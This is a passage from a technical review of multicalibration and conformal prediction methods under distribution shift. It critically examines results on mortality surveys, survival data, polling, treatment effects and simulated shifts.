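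Adding features to Φ provides more functions of Φ for enforcing accuracy but leaves fewer shifts to protect against. When Φ includes every feature, the set for invariance contains only constant functions.

| Features in Φ | Squared error in the source | Squared error with swapped wards |
|---|---|---|
| Age and ward | 0.137 | 0.405 |
| Age | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| None | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The analyst cannot determine which row to choose using only source data from a single hospital. The choice requires knowledge of which relations are stable, or data from several environments across which the unstable relations differ.

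### MC-PseudoLabel

The usual boosting algorithm cannot enforce a joint audit, because it would have to add a multiple of h(x, y) to the prediction, and a new patient's outcome y is unknown. Wu and colleagues propose *MC-PseudoLabel*, which starts from a trained model and works as follows.

1. Round the model's predictions to a grid of levels.
2. At each level, fit a linear regression of the outcomes on the audit functions h(x, y). The fitted values are the *pseudolabels*.
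3. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the features alone.
4. Repeat until the gap between the squared errors of the model and of the pseudolabels stops shrinking.

If the gap falls to α/B or less, the model passes the audit with tolerance α for every h in the class whose square never exceeds B. The model's squared error can rise as the algorithm runs, because the algorithm may remove information that was useful in the source, so the proof that MCBoost stops does not apply here. If the class contains an impossible audit such as h = y, the gap never shrinks and the algorithm returns the starting model.

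Wu and colleagues prove convergence to the best predictor based on Φ for normally distributed data and linear audit functions. Suppose Y is X₁ plus noise, X₂ is Y plus noise of the same variance, and only the relation between X₁ and Y is stable. The best source predictor gives X₁ and X₂ equal weight. With Y − X₂ as the audit function, X₂'s share of the weight halves every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. Convergence is slower when the unstable feature predicts the outcome better.

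The analyst has to estimate the joint ratios. With several environments, the analyst can train a classifier to predict which environment a record came from, given its features and outcome, and use the classifier's probabilities to construct the audit functions. With only one environment, Wu and colleagues assume that the target contains a larger share of people for whom a preliminary model is badly wrong than the source does, and they use that model's squared error as the audit function. The source data cannot confirm this assumption.

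### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues first simulated data with nine stable features and one unstable feature. The unstable feature was 1.25 or 0.75 times the outcome, plus noise, in the two training environments, and −1 times the outcome in the test environment. MC-PseudoLabel performed about as well as most competing methods did at their best settings, which an analyst could find only with target data.

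They then used three real datasets. ACSIncome is for predicting personal income from US census records, and its environments are groups of occupations. PovertyMap is for estimating poverty from satellite images. Its environments are urban and rural areas, and the test data come from different countries. VesselPower is for predicting a ship's power consumption. It has a single source, and the target differs from it in time and wind speed. For PovertyMap, the table gives the lower of the urban and rural correlations between predictions and outcomes, so higher is better. For the other two, it gives the root-mean-square error. The ± figures are standard errors.

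| | ACSIncome (error) | PovertyMap (correlation) | VesselPower (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 1.92 ± 0.23 |
| Best competing method | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 1.69 ± 0.20 |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 1.61 ± 0.20 |
| Ordinary training on target data | 0.332 ± 0.001 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 1.18 ± 0.01 |

Only the ACSIncome improvement is clearly larger than the noise. It closes about 38% of the gap between ordinary training on the source and training on target data. The improvement on VesselPower closes about 42% of the gap, but the standard errors, from three repetitions, are nearly as large as the improvement. The improvement on PovertyMap closes about 9%. The standard errors there also reflect how much the five data splits differ in difficulty, so they may exaggerate the uncertainty of the comparison. On PovertyMap, all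 nine competing methods did worse than ordinary training, including the one based on Wald's work, which penalises miscalibration in each environment during training.

Wu and colleagues chose each method's settings for the table by its performance on held-out source data. When they used target data instead, MC-PseudoLabel still had the lowest error on ACSIncome (0.411, against 0.433 for the next best method), but other methods did slightly better on the other two datasets. Part of its advantage is therefore that it is easier to tune with source data. On VesselPower, source error explained 96% of the variation in target error across runs of MC-PseudoLabel, but only 50% for ordinary training.

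These tests measure overall accuracy on data where the features also shift, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from handling concept shift.

### Prediction sets under joint shifts

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* applies the same idea to coverage. It asks for

Eₛ[ w(X, Y) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every w in a linear class of functions of features and outcome. A hospital that expects more long stays could include the group of patients who stay longer than ten days. The method fits a threshold q(x, y) from this class by minimising the pinball loss on the calibration records, where the outcomes are known. A new patient's set then contains every candidate outcome y whose score is at most q(x, y), so a stay of 12 days may face a different threshold from a stay of 5. Separate calibration for each class of a classification problem is a special case.

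The proof is the same as for quantile regression on features, with (x, y) in place of x. Coverage is approximately 1 − α in every target whose joint ratio is in the class. The bound on the coverage error grows in proportion to the largest value of the ratio. The method fits only one regression, but checking every candidate outcome can be slow if there are many.

Prediction sets can pass audits that no single prediction can, because a set may contain both answers. For example, a set can have 90% coverage both among patients with a disease and among those without it. This requires larger sets. Suppose the analyst wants 90% coverage under every possible joint shift of a yes-or-no outcome. For each x, the set must then contain "yes" at least 90% of the time, in case all patients with that x in the target have the disease, and "no" at least 90% of the time, in case none do. The average set therefore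 contains at least 1.8 of the two possible answers, which makes it almost useless.

Tests on real data used more modest classes of functions w. One predicted income in up to 31 US states when each test person's state was unavailable. The method estimated the probability of each state from features and outcome, or from prediction and outcome, and used these probabilities as the functions w. Its coverage in each state was closer to the intended level than with split conformal prediction or a method that uses the largest threshold of any state. Another test used toxic online comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by demographic mentions and toxicity. The method had the most accurate coverage when groups averaged more than 500 calibration records, but with an average of 250, separate calibration for toxic and non-toxic comments did better. The test records came from the same populations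 as the calibration records, so these experiments measure coverage within groups, not under a new kind of shift.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that target features cannot replace an assumption about the shift. Two targets can have identical features but differ in who has a disease. In one, the disease occurs only among patients who resemble known cases, and in the other it also occurs among patients who look healthy. To cover 90% of cases in the second target, a method must include the disease in the prediction sets of many healthy-looking patients, which makes those sets needlessly large in the first. No method can tell the two targets apart without target outcomes, even with unlimited source data and target features.

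With target outcomes, the analyst can estimate a threshold for each class directly. Han and colleagues show that estimating thresholds for K classes to within ε requires a number of labelled target records that grows in proportion to K · log K / ε², if the analyst fixes the number of records per class in advance. Their method sets a finite threshold for a class only if it has enough records, and otherwise includes that class in every prediction set. With ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, it needs at least 57 records per class. For a disease that affects 1% of the target population, the analyst would have to sample about 5,700 patients at random to collect 57 cases.

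## Tests on real populations

Researchers can detect concept shift only from target outcomes, so a realistic test needs a target whose outcomes they know but withhold until every method has made its estimate. The mortality study by Kim and colleagues has this design, with NHANES III (1988 to 1994) as the source and the 1994 NHIS as the target. Death certificates show who in each survey died within fifteen years.

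### Six estimates of mortality

The study compares six ways of estimating mortality in NHIS. It uses ten features: age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, family income, region, smoking, state of health and body mass index.

- **Source average.** The NHANES figure, unchanged.
- **IPSW.** NHANES outcomes, weighted with a single propensity score for the two surveys.
- **IPSW by subgroup.** The same, with a separate propensity score for each demographic group.
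- **Plain forest.** A random forest (the average of many decision trees) learned from NHANES, with its predictions averaged over the NHIS records.
- **Hybrid forest.** A random forest learned from NHANES records that carry propensity weights, so that they resemble NHIS.
- **Corrected forest.** The plain forest after MCBoost, with ridge regression as the auditor and only NHANES data. Kim and colleagues call it multicalibrated.

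The table gives the errors in percentage points. A positive error means the estimate is too high. The last two rows are calculated from the absolute errors of the twelve groups above them.

| Target | NHIS mortality (%) | Source average | IPSW | IPSW by subgroup | Plain forest | Hybrid forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
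| Men | 18.77 | 11.80 | 2.51 | 0.91 | −0.34 | −1.34 | 0.11 |
| Women | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.90 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 6.03 | 5.18 | 1.76 |
| Age 25–44 | 3.86 | 1.84 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Age 45–64 | 17.66 | 5.05 | −0.75 | −0.41 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| Age 65–69 | 45.52 | 3.09 | −4.23 | −5.23 | −3.52 | −5.40 | −1.99 |
| Age 70–74 | 60.03 | 4.21 | −1.36 | 0.47 | −3.02 | −4.07 | 0.61 |
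| Age 75 and over | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 2.19 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −0.66 | −1.30 | −0.52 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 2.84 | 1.55 |
| Other | 8.96 | 6.66 | −0.02 | −3.54 | 3.52 | 2.44 | −2.06 |
| Average error, 12 groups | | 6.50 | 2.02 | 1.66 | 2.14 | 2.10 | 1.11 |
| Largest error, 12 groups | | 18.55 | 4.23 | 5.23 | 6.03 | 5.40 | 2.19 |

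Across all of NHIS, the corrected forest reduces the error from 10.10 points to 0.52. Only the hybrid forest does better, at 0.35, but its training used the NHIS features.

The hybrid's lead comes from errors that cancel. A forest's overall error is the average of its errors in the six age bands, weighted by each band's share of NHIS. The hybrid's overestimate for the youngest adults adds 0.69 points to its overall error, and its underestimates for people aged 65 to 74 subtract 0.46. If the errors in all age bands had the same sign, the overall error would be 1.3 points for the hybrid and 0.9 for the corrected forest.

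IPSW went wrong in a different way, apparently because its weights left the NHANES sample older than the NHIS population. Weighting its age-band errors by the NHIS age shares gives −0.3 points, whereas its actual overall error was +2.37. The same calculation by sex or by ethnicity comes within 0.1 points of the actual error, so the weights seem to have got those proportions about right. Imputation cannot make this kind of mistake, because it averages over the NHIS records themselves.

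### Twelve subgroups as targets

Each demographic group in NHIS also serves as a separate target. The corrected forest beats the plain forest in eleven of the twelve groups, all except people aged 75 and over. It beats IPSW by subgroup in seven groups.

The corrected forest has the smallest error in only three of the twelve groups, the same number as IPSW, IPSW by subgroup and the hybrid forest. But its largest error is 2.19 points, while every other method is off by more than four points in at least one group. In all twelve groups, it satisfies the inequality that defines universal adaptability, with IPSW by subgroup as the benchmark and an allowance β of 1.4 points.

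That allowance is needed for the youngest adults. The corrected forest estimates their mortality at 3.99%, but the true figure is 2.23%, a relative error of 79%. The NHANES average for the same age band, 3.81%, would have been slightly better. The plain forest's estimate was 8.26%, more than twice the NHANES average, so MCBoost still helped a great deal.

The corrected forest's errors are positive for the youngest and oldest people and negative for those in between. Ridge regression would leave this pattern if it used age as a single linear feature, because a straight line cannot fit a U-shaped error. An auditor that used age bands or decision trees might have removed it.

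Some of the pattern may be noise. The article's tables give no uncertainty intervals, but if NHIS were a simple random sample, the standard error of its mortality figure would be roughly 0.3 percentage points overall, 0.3 for ages 18 to 24 and 1.6 for ages 65 to 69. Survey weights usually make these errors larger. NHANES adds sampling error too, and only about 310 of its participants belong to the "other" ethnic category.

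By this standard, the difference between 0.52 and 0.35 means little, and the error of −1.99 at ages 65 to 69 could be chance. The error of 1.76 among the youngest adults is harder to attribute to chance, and the improvement from 10.10 to 0.52 is far too large for it. The eleven wins out of twelve are weaker evidence than they seem because the groups overlap. Every participant is counted three times, by sex, by age and by ethnicity.

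### What one pair of surveys can show

The error of 0.52 points combines the remaining audit error, the unaudited part of the density ratio and any concept shift. All three may be small, or two large ones may cancel.

The covariate shift assumption could easily fail here. Some NHANES participants entered the study up to six years before the NHIS interviews, and medical treatment may have improved in between. The surveys may also have asked about health or smoking differently, so that the same recorded answer describes different people.

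The table gives weak evidence for the assumption. Mortality is higher in NHANES than in NHIS in every age band, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. If people in NHIS lived longer than people in NHANES with the same features, the corrected forest should overestimate mortality at nearly every age. It overestimates in four bands and underestimates in two, and its errors are mostly much smaller than the differences between the surveys. The recorded features therefore seem to explain most of those differences.

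The researchers had outcomes for both surveys, so they could have pooled the records and tested directly whether knowing which survey a person came from improves the prediction of death once the ten features are known. They assumed that it doesn't and reported no such test.

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about other targets. All twelve groups come from the same year of the same American survey and answered the same questions. Universal adaptability is meant to hold for many targets, such as hospitals that differ in their patients, treatments and record-keeping. The test on one pair of surveys could have shown that the method fails in practice, and it didn't. Estimating how often the method works would require many pairs.

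### Outcomes that the study ends too early to see

Many medical studies end before the researchers have seen every patient's outcome. If a patient moves away after two years without a heart attack, the researchers know only that any first heart attack came later. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. The audits described so far need an outcome Y for every source record, so they cannot use censored records directly.

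Ye and Li (2024), in *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, fill the gap with *pseudo-observations*. They start from the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard estimate of the share of patients who are still free of the event at time t. It goes through the events in order and multiplies together the shares of patients under observation who got past each one. Let Ŝ(t) be this estimate from all N patients, and Ŝ₋ᵢ(t) the estimate without patient i. The pseudo-observation for patient i is

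θᵢ(t) = N · Ŝ(t) − (N − 1) · Ŝ₋ᵢ(t)

It measures how much the patient contributes to the estimate. Without censoring, it is 1 for a patient who has not had the event by time t and 0 for one who has.

In an example with four patients, the first leaves the study after one year without a heart attack, the second has a heart attack after two years, and the other two stay free of heart attacks for five. Of the three patients still under observation at two years, two do not have a heart attack then, so the estimated three-year survival is 2/3. The pseudo-observations at three years are 0.67, −0.33, 1.17 and 1.17. Their average equals the survival estimate, as it should, although three of the four lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Ye and Li found that forcing pseudo-observations into that range made predictions worse.

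MCBoost can then use θᵢ(t) in place of Y. The same construction works for the *restricted mean survival time*, the average time free of the event up to some limit. The bound for target averages carries over, but the pseudo-observations add noise, and the number of records that guarantees a tolerance of α grows faster than 1/α². The algorithm also runs separately for each time t, so it can predict that a patient is more likely to survive four years than three, which is impossible.

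The proof needs a stronger version of covariate shift, in which the distributions of survival time and censoring time given the features are the same in source and target. A target hospital that loses track of its patients more often than the source did, for reasons the features don't capture, would violate this assumption. The simplest version of the proof also requires censoring to be unrelated to the features. Ye and Li relax this requirement by weighting the pseudo-observations according to each patient's estimated chance of remaining under observation.

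Ye and Li first tested the method on simulated patients with two continuous and two yes-or-no features. Each simulation had 400 target records and 600 source records, with the source records split into 400 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for validation. They ran 100 simulations for each strength of shift. A difference of one standard deviation in the combined effect of the continuous features changed the odds of belonging to the source by a factor of about 2.9 in the mildest shift and about 24 in the strongest.

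IPSW and the multicalibrated predictors did about equally well under the mild shift. Under the strong shift, IPSW and the uncorrected linear models and random forests gave poor estimates, while the multicalibrated versions remained accurate, including within subgroups. Logistic regression was the correct model for the shift at every strength, so IPSW probably failed because of a few very large weights. Neither ridge regression nor a decision tree was consistently better as the auditor. The results were similar with 13 features, 1,500 source records and 300 target records.

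### From kidney patients to a general cohort

Ye and Li tested on real data from two American studies of cardiovascular disease. The source was the Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort (CRIC), which enrolled adults with kidney disease, about half of whom had diabetes. The target came from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which followed 6,814 people aged 45 to 84 who had no symptoms of cardiovascular disease at the start.

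Everyone in CRIC had reduced kidney function, so Ye and Li kept only MESA participants who did too. Otherwise, most of the target would have had no counterpart in the source. They also dropped incomplete records and kept only White and Black participants, which left 1,514 people in the source and 383 in the target. The 13 features included age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index, diabetes and hypertension. The event was a heart attack, cardiac arrest, angina that required surgery or a similar procedure, or death from coronary heart disease.

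The two groups differed considerably, with more diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular events in CRIC. The source average was a poor estimate of survival in MESA. Multicalibrated linear models and random forests had smaller errors than both IPSW and the same models without correction. Treating deaths from other causes as a competing risk instead of as censoring changed almost nothing.

The article plots these errors as curves on a logarithmic scale, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was. The target had only 383 people, so sampling error could also hide moderate differences between methods. If 5% of them had an event by a certain time, the standard error of the survival figure would be about 1.1 percentage points. The curves also stop at time 5, apparently in years, although the aim was to predict ten-year risk.

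The test also seems to have been fairly easy. Events were rare in both groups, and the restricted mean survival times were very similar, so there was little shift in that quantity to correct.

The corrected predictors ranked individual patients poorly. Ye and Li measured this with the *concordance index*, the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Random ranking scores about 0.5. Multicalibration raised the index or left it about the same, but in the plots of Ye and Li's earlier version, it lies between roughly 0.53 and 0.61 for the whole target population. For diabetics it lies between 0.32 and 0.42, which is worse than chance, though the small number of events makes this range unreliable. A health authority could still use such a predictor to estimate an average, but it would not help a doctor choose which diabetic patients to treat first.

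The assumption about survival given the features is at least as doubtful here as in the mortality study. MESA accepted only people without symptoms, so unless the 13 features record earlier heart disease, a CRIC patient may have a higher risk than a MESA participant with the same features.

Ye and Li (2026) list the main applications of multicalibration boosting: the tests on face photographs and census income, the mortality study and this survival study. All four used existing research data, and none followed a predictor in routine use, where doctors act on the predictions and the patients keep changing.

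### Coverage on crime data and cell images

Gibbs and colleagues tested their prediction sets on real data about violent crime in American communities, but without a second population. In each random split of the data, they simulated shifts by reweighting the 694 communities reserved for testing. Reweighting by features cannot change the distribution of crime rates given those features, so the method's main assumption, covariate shift, holds automatically. The tests therefore measure how well the method handles real outcomes and limited samples, but not whether that assumption is realistic.

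Gibbs and colleagues also tested how well the method estimates its own coverage shortfall. They picked two communities and, for each, gave more weight to test communities that resembled it, which reduced the effective sample size from 694 to about 275. Coverage missed the 90% target in both cases, but the estimates from the calibration data predicted it very accurately. *Localised conformal prediction*, a method by Guan that gives more weight to similar calibration records, missed by similar amounts and gave no estimate of the error.

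They also compared their method with *conformalised quantile regression*, which learns lower and upper limits for the outcome that vary with the features, then shifts each limit by a constant to get the right average coverage. On the crime data, it had the right coverage on average but not after reweighting by individual features, even though its sets are wider where outcomes are harder to predict. The errors were fairly small when the limits came from linear quantile regression.

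The two techniques can work together. When Gibbs and colleagues replaced the constants with linear functions of the features, the randomised version of their method had almost exactly 90% coverage under each of these reweightings, and the sets were about as large as before. However, in a simulation where no feature was related to the outcome, adding more features to the class made the sets larger and the worst coverage errors bigger.

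The second dataset is the collection of cell images that Joshi and colleagues later used to test their method. It covers 51 laboratory experiments with four cell types. A neural network trained on 37 of the experiments predicts the genetic treatment, but small differences in laboratory conditions make its predictions more reliable in some experiments than in others. Calibrating the predictions separately for each experiment would fix this for known experiments, but would not help with a new image of unknown origin.

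Gibbs and colleagues therefore trained a second model to estimate, from the image alone, the probability that it came from each of the 14 remaining experiments. They used these probabilities as the features for their thresholds. This is a natural choice, because by Bayes' rule the density ratio between experiment j and the pooled images is

w(x) = P(j | x) / P(j)

If the estimated probabilities are accurate, the class contains the density ratio of every experiment. Split conformal prediction had very uneven coverage across experiments and cell types, while the new method's coverage was close to 90% in all of them. Replacing the estimated probabilities with the main directions of variation in the network's internal features worked about as well.

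The calibration and test images came from the same 14 experiments, so the method was tested only on groups included in its calibration data. A new experiment poses a harder problem because its density ratio may not be a combination of the old ones. Joshi and colleagues came closer to testing this by leaving out a whole experiment each time, but their method needs unlabelled images from the new experiment.

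## Tests with shifts of controlled size

The mortality study compared two surveys, so researchers could not vary the size or form of the shift between them. When researchers simulate a shift, they choose the density ratio. They can increase the shift until a method fails and check whether the failure depends on the form of the ratio, as the theory predicts. As with the reweighted crime data, the covariate shift assumption holds by construction, so these tests cannot show how realistic it is.

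### Voters in opinion polls

Kim and colleagues built such a test from data collected by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The source data are 31,319 online interviews with volunteers, and the reference data are 20,000 observations from high-quality surveys. The outcome is whether a person voted in the 2014 midterm election, and the features are age, sex, education, ethnicity and region.

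They first fitted a propensity score σ(x) to the two datasets and then raised its odds to a power q:

[ (1 − σ(x)) / σ(x) ]^q

With q = 0 there is no shift, and with q = 1 the shift is the estimated difference between the datasets. Setting q = 2 squares the relative weights, so a group with three times the weight of another at q = 1 has nine times its weight at q = 2.

The fitted score was either a logistic regression with a separate effect for each feature, a logistic regression that also included all pairwise interactions, or a decision tree. Everybody in the same cell of a tree has the same odds, and raising the odds to the power q keeps them equal, so an auditor that can represent the tree's cells covers the shift for every q. In a logistic regression, q multiplies the exponent, so a larger q makes the ratio more curved and harder for a linear auditor to approximate. For a single normally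 distributed feature whose mean differs by 0.3 standard deviations at q = 1, the best linear approximation has a root-mean-square error of 0.06 at q = 1, 0.27 at q = 2 and 0.66 at q = 3.

The article shows the results as curves, which the table describes in words.

| Method | Error as q increases |
|---|---|
| Source average | Grows linearly under all three forms |
| IPSW, logistic regression | Almost no bias even under extreme shifts, but high variance, especially under the logistic forms |
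| IPSW with trimmed scores | Much lower variance, but larger errors under extreme shifts |
| Plain forest | Grows linearly, but slowly under the tree form |
| Forest trained on weighted records | Smaller than for the plain forest, but considerable under the logistic forms |
| Forest audited with ridge regression | Low overall and comparable to IPSW, with moderate variance |
| Forest audited with decision trees | Low under the tree form, considerable under the logistic forms |

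The last two rows are the most informative. Both methods start from a random forest and use the same source data and boosting algorithm, so the difference in their results must come from the auditor. A logistic shift changes the weights along all five features at once, and ridge regression can correct for all of them together, whereas a small tree can split on only a few. Even the plain forest's error grew slowly under the tree form, so that shift was apparently easier, and the tree auditor's success there is weaker evidence.

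IPSW has high variance because of its weights. If the logarithm of the weights is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 at q = 1, the 31,319 interviews have an effective sample size of about 24,400 at q = 1, 11,500 at q = 2 and 570 at q = 4. The ridge-audited forest roughly matched IPSW without training on target data.

### Effects of a treatment

A doctor may want to know how much a treatment would change a patient's outcome. No record contains this, because each patient either received the treatment or did not. Let Y(1) be the outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. The *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is the average difference among people with features x:

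τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, estimate it as follows.

1. Fit one regression to the treated patients and another to the untreated patients.
2. Correct each regression with MCBoost, using held-out records of treated patients for the first and of untreated patients for the second.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first.

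If each corrected regression has an average error of at most α in a target, the estimated average effect there is off by at most 2α. But each regression has its own source population, so the audit class must contain two density ratios. For the treated patients, the ratio is

w₁(x) = w(x) · P(treated) / P(treated | X = x)

where w is the usual ratio between the target and the whole source. Suppose old people are twice as common in the target, and half of all source patients received the treatment but only a quarter of the old ones did. The ratio for old people is then 2 × 0.5/0.25 = 4. The method also assumes that no unrecorded feature affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, a problem known as *confounding*.

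Kern and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with ten features. They used between 500 and 5,000 training records, plus 500 more for the audit, and ran each setting 25 times. As in the polling experiment, they raised the weights that define the target to a power s, which ranged from 0 to 2.

In the first simulation, the treatment effect was 3x₁ + 5x₂, and the shift made people with high values of both features more common. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effects. For comparison, the variance of the true effect in the source is about 34. A *causal forest* is a random forest designed to estimate treatment effects directly. The reweighted version also uses features from the target.

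| Training records | s | Separate regressions | Corrected with ridge | Causal forest | Reweighted causal forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 15.0 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 34.8 | 22.5 | 39.1 | 33.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 40.2 | 22.7 | 54.0 | 100.2 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 14.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 41.0 |

With 500 training records, the correction nearly halved the error under the strongest shift. Some of this improvement may come from the 500 audit records, which the other methods did not get. But extra data cannot explain all of it, because uncorrected regressions trained on 2,000 records still had an error of 25.4 under that shift. A causal forest trained on 2,000 records had a lower error of 20.0.

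With 5,000 records, the causal forest had a lower error than the corrected regressions at every strength of shift, and less than half their error when there was no shift. An analyst who corrects a simple method instead of using a specialised one gives up this efficiency.

The correction can also raise the error when there is no shift. An audit with decision trees did so at every training size, by between 51% and 63%. The evidence for ridge regression is less clear, because a few bad runs may have raised its error to 23.7 in the first row. Under a very mild shift (s = 0.25), the correction lowered the error from 18.4 to 13.8. With 2,000 records and s = 1, the ridge-corrected regressions must have included a bad run, since their average error was 541, compared with about 14 in the neighbouring settings. If 24 of the 25 runs had an error of 14, the remaining one had an error of about 13,000.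 An analyst should therefore check that a corrected predictor still gives plausible values before publishing it.

In the second simulation, the effect depended on all ten features. The best starting point was usually a *doubly robust learner*, which uses the two regressions and the estimated probability of treatment to construct a noisy estimate of each patient's effect, then fits a regression to these estimates. With 500 training records, correcting it with ridge regression lowered the error from 49.0 to 36.2 without a shift and from 143.8 to 114.8 under the strongest one. The correction therefore did no harm here without a shift, but the error still roughly tripled under the strongest shift. Under that shift, the estimated average effect was off by 9.4 before the correction and 7.1 after it.

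This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the algorithm stopped after five rounds whether or not the predictor had passed the audit. Kern and colleagues limited the number of rounds and used small steps to avoid fitting noise in the 500 audit records. The bound of 2α then holds only if α is the size of the remaining violation, which may be large.

Knowing the target sometimes helped a great deal. In the second simulation, with 5,000 records and s = 1, the reweighted causal forest estimated the average effect to within 0.2, while the corrected doubly robust learner was off by 4.6. But under the strongest shift in the first simulation, reweighting made the causal forest much worse.

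### Correcting an observational study with a small trial

Confounding is common in observational studies, where patients and their doctors choose the treatment. A randomised trial avoids it but is often small, and its participants may differ from the people who later receive the treatment. Kern and colleagues therefore also fit the two regressions to observational data and use trial records for the audit.

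The simulation used a trial of 500 patients. The target had the same features as the observational study, and the trial population differed from the target by a varying amount. The table gives the mean squared errors for the version in which only the observational study, with 500 records, is confounded.

| Method | Trial resembles target (s = 0) | Strongest shift (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions, observational data | 108.9 | 108.8 |
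| The same, corrected with ridge on trial data | 45.4 | 44.5 |
| The same, corrected with trees on trial data | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Causal forest, trial data only | 5.2 | 126.0 |

In this simulation, the observational data are not worth using if the trial resembles the target. Otherwise, combining them with the trial data is much better than using either alone.

The error of the tree-corrected regressions falls by more than half as the trial becomes less like the target, probably because two errors cancel. The drop can't come from protection against the shift, because a less similar trial contains less information about the target. Under the strongest shift, the uncorrected regressions overestimated the average effect by 9.4, while the causal forest trained on the trial underestimated it by 10.0. The tree-corrected regressions overestimated it by 2.3. If both errors had been in the same direction,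 the correction would probably have helped much less.

The real-data example comes from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in both an observational study and a trial. Kern and colleagues used 52,335 observational records and 14,531 trial records to estimate the therapy's effect on systolic blood pressure. Women who took hormones had an average pressure 3.2 mmHg lower than the others in the observational study, but 0.5 mmHg higher in the trial. Confounding easily explains the difference, because the women who took hormones in the observational study started with pressures 3.5 mmHg lower.

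The regressions were trained on half of the observational records, corrected with between 250 and 1,500 records from one half of the trial, and tested on the other half. When the only features were age and ethnicity, the correction reduced the error in both the average effect and the individual effects. Training on the small trial samples alone gave estimates of the average effect that were correct on average but varied a lot between samples, and the estimates of individual effects were inaccurate.

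When the features also included smoking, body mass index and initial blood pressure, the correction no longer helped. The observational estimates were already good, presumably because initial blood pressure accounts for much of the confounding.

Nobody knows the true individual effects, so the researchers compared each method with estimates that other methods produced from the trial's test half. The case study shows that a small trial can correct for confounding. It does not test whether the corrected predictor works in a new population, because the audit and test records came from the same trial.

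### Targets with curved boundaries

Ye and Li's covariate-shift simulations, in which tree auditors helped much more than constant or linear ones, use an outcome that makes this result easy to understand. The outcome depends on five continuous and two yes-or-no features. The continuous part is a linear function plus

0.8 · sin(X₁) − 0.5 · (X₂² − 1) + 0.4 · X₁X₂

The targets are groups and weightings defined by X₁ and X₂, so they concentrate on people for whom a linear model is most wrong.

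The second term shows why a linear auditor cannot repair this. X₂ has a standard normal distribution, so X₂² − 1 averages zero and is uncorrelated with X₂. A linear regression of the outcome therefore leaves the whole term in the residuals, and so does every later linear audit. For people with X₂ = 2 or X₂ = −2, the term equals −1.5, so omitting it makes the prediction 1.5 too high, about three times the standard deviation of the noise in the baseline group. The error would not show up in the average for a target population whose shift is linear in X₂, because the overestimates at both ends cancel the underestimates in the middle, but it would show up if the target contained mostly people from the two ends. A tree can find the error by separating the ends from the middle.

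A random forest can already fit curves, and in the same simulations its starting squared error was often lower than the linear model's. But its average errors within demographic groups could be larger, which is another reason to audit a predictor that looks accurate overall.

Ye and Li also varied the features available to the auditor. When they withheld the two yes-or-no features that define the demographic groups and did not audit the groups separately, the average errors in those groups hardly changed, even with trees. Dividing the predictions into more buckets also made little difference. Auditing each group separately made even a constant correction useful, except when the starting model was linear and had already used the group features. The results for prediction limits were similar. The audits brought coverage closer to the intended 90% and improved it most in underrepresented groups.

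### Coverage under chosen reweightings

Gibbs and colleagues tested their prediction sets on simulated data with a single feature x between 0 and 5. Both the average outcome and its spread vary with x, so the constant-width band of split conformal prediction is too narrow in some places and too wide in others.

The first test uses every interval with endpoints at multiples of 0.5 as a group. There are 55 such intervals, and many overlap, but the threshold function needs only ten free values because each interval is a union of some of the ten shortest ones. The randomised version of the method had the intended 90% coverage overall and in the two intervals examined, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. Split conformal prediction reached 90% only overall.

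The second test uses smooth shifts. Each one weights people by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function of x:

f(x) = exp( −(x − μ)² / (2σ²) )

The class contains a constant and five of these functions. Three are broad, with σ = 1 and centres μ at 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The other two are narrow, with σ = 0.2 and centres at 1.5 and 3.5. The method had 90% coverage without a shift and under each of the two narrow shifts, while split conformal prediction again reached this only without a shift. All the tested shifts belong to the class, so the results confirm that the method has the coverage the theorem guarantees, but they do not show how it performs under shifts outside the class.

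In a third test, the method no longer receives a list of shifts and instead uses a kernel class with similarity exp(−12.5 · (x − x′)²) and a small penalty. Exact 90% coverage is then no longer guaranteed, but the method's estimates of its coverage under two Gaussian shifts matched the coverage that Gibbs and colleagues measured. The kernel corresponds to a Gaussian with σ = 0.2, the same width as the narrow shifts in the second test, and shifts narrower than that would be harder to handle.

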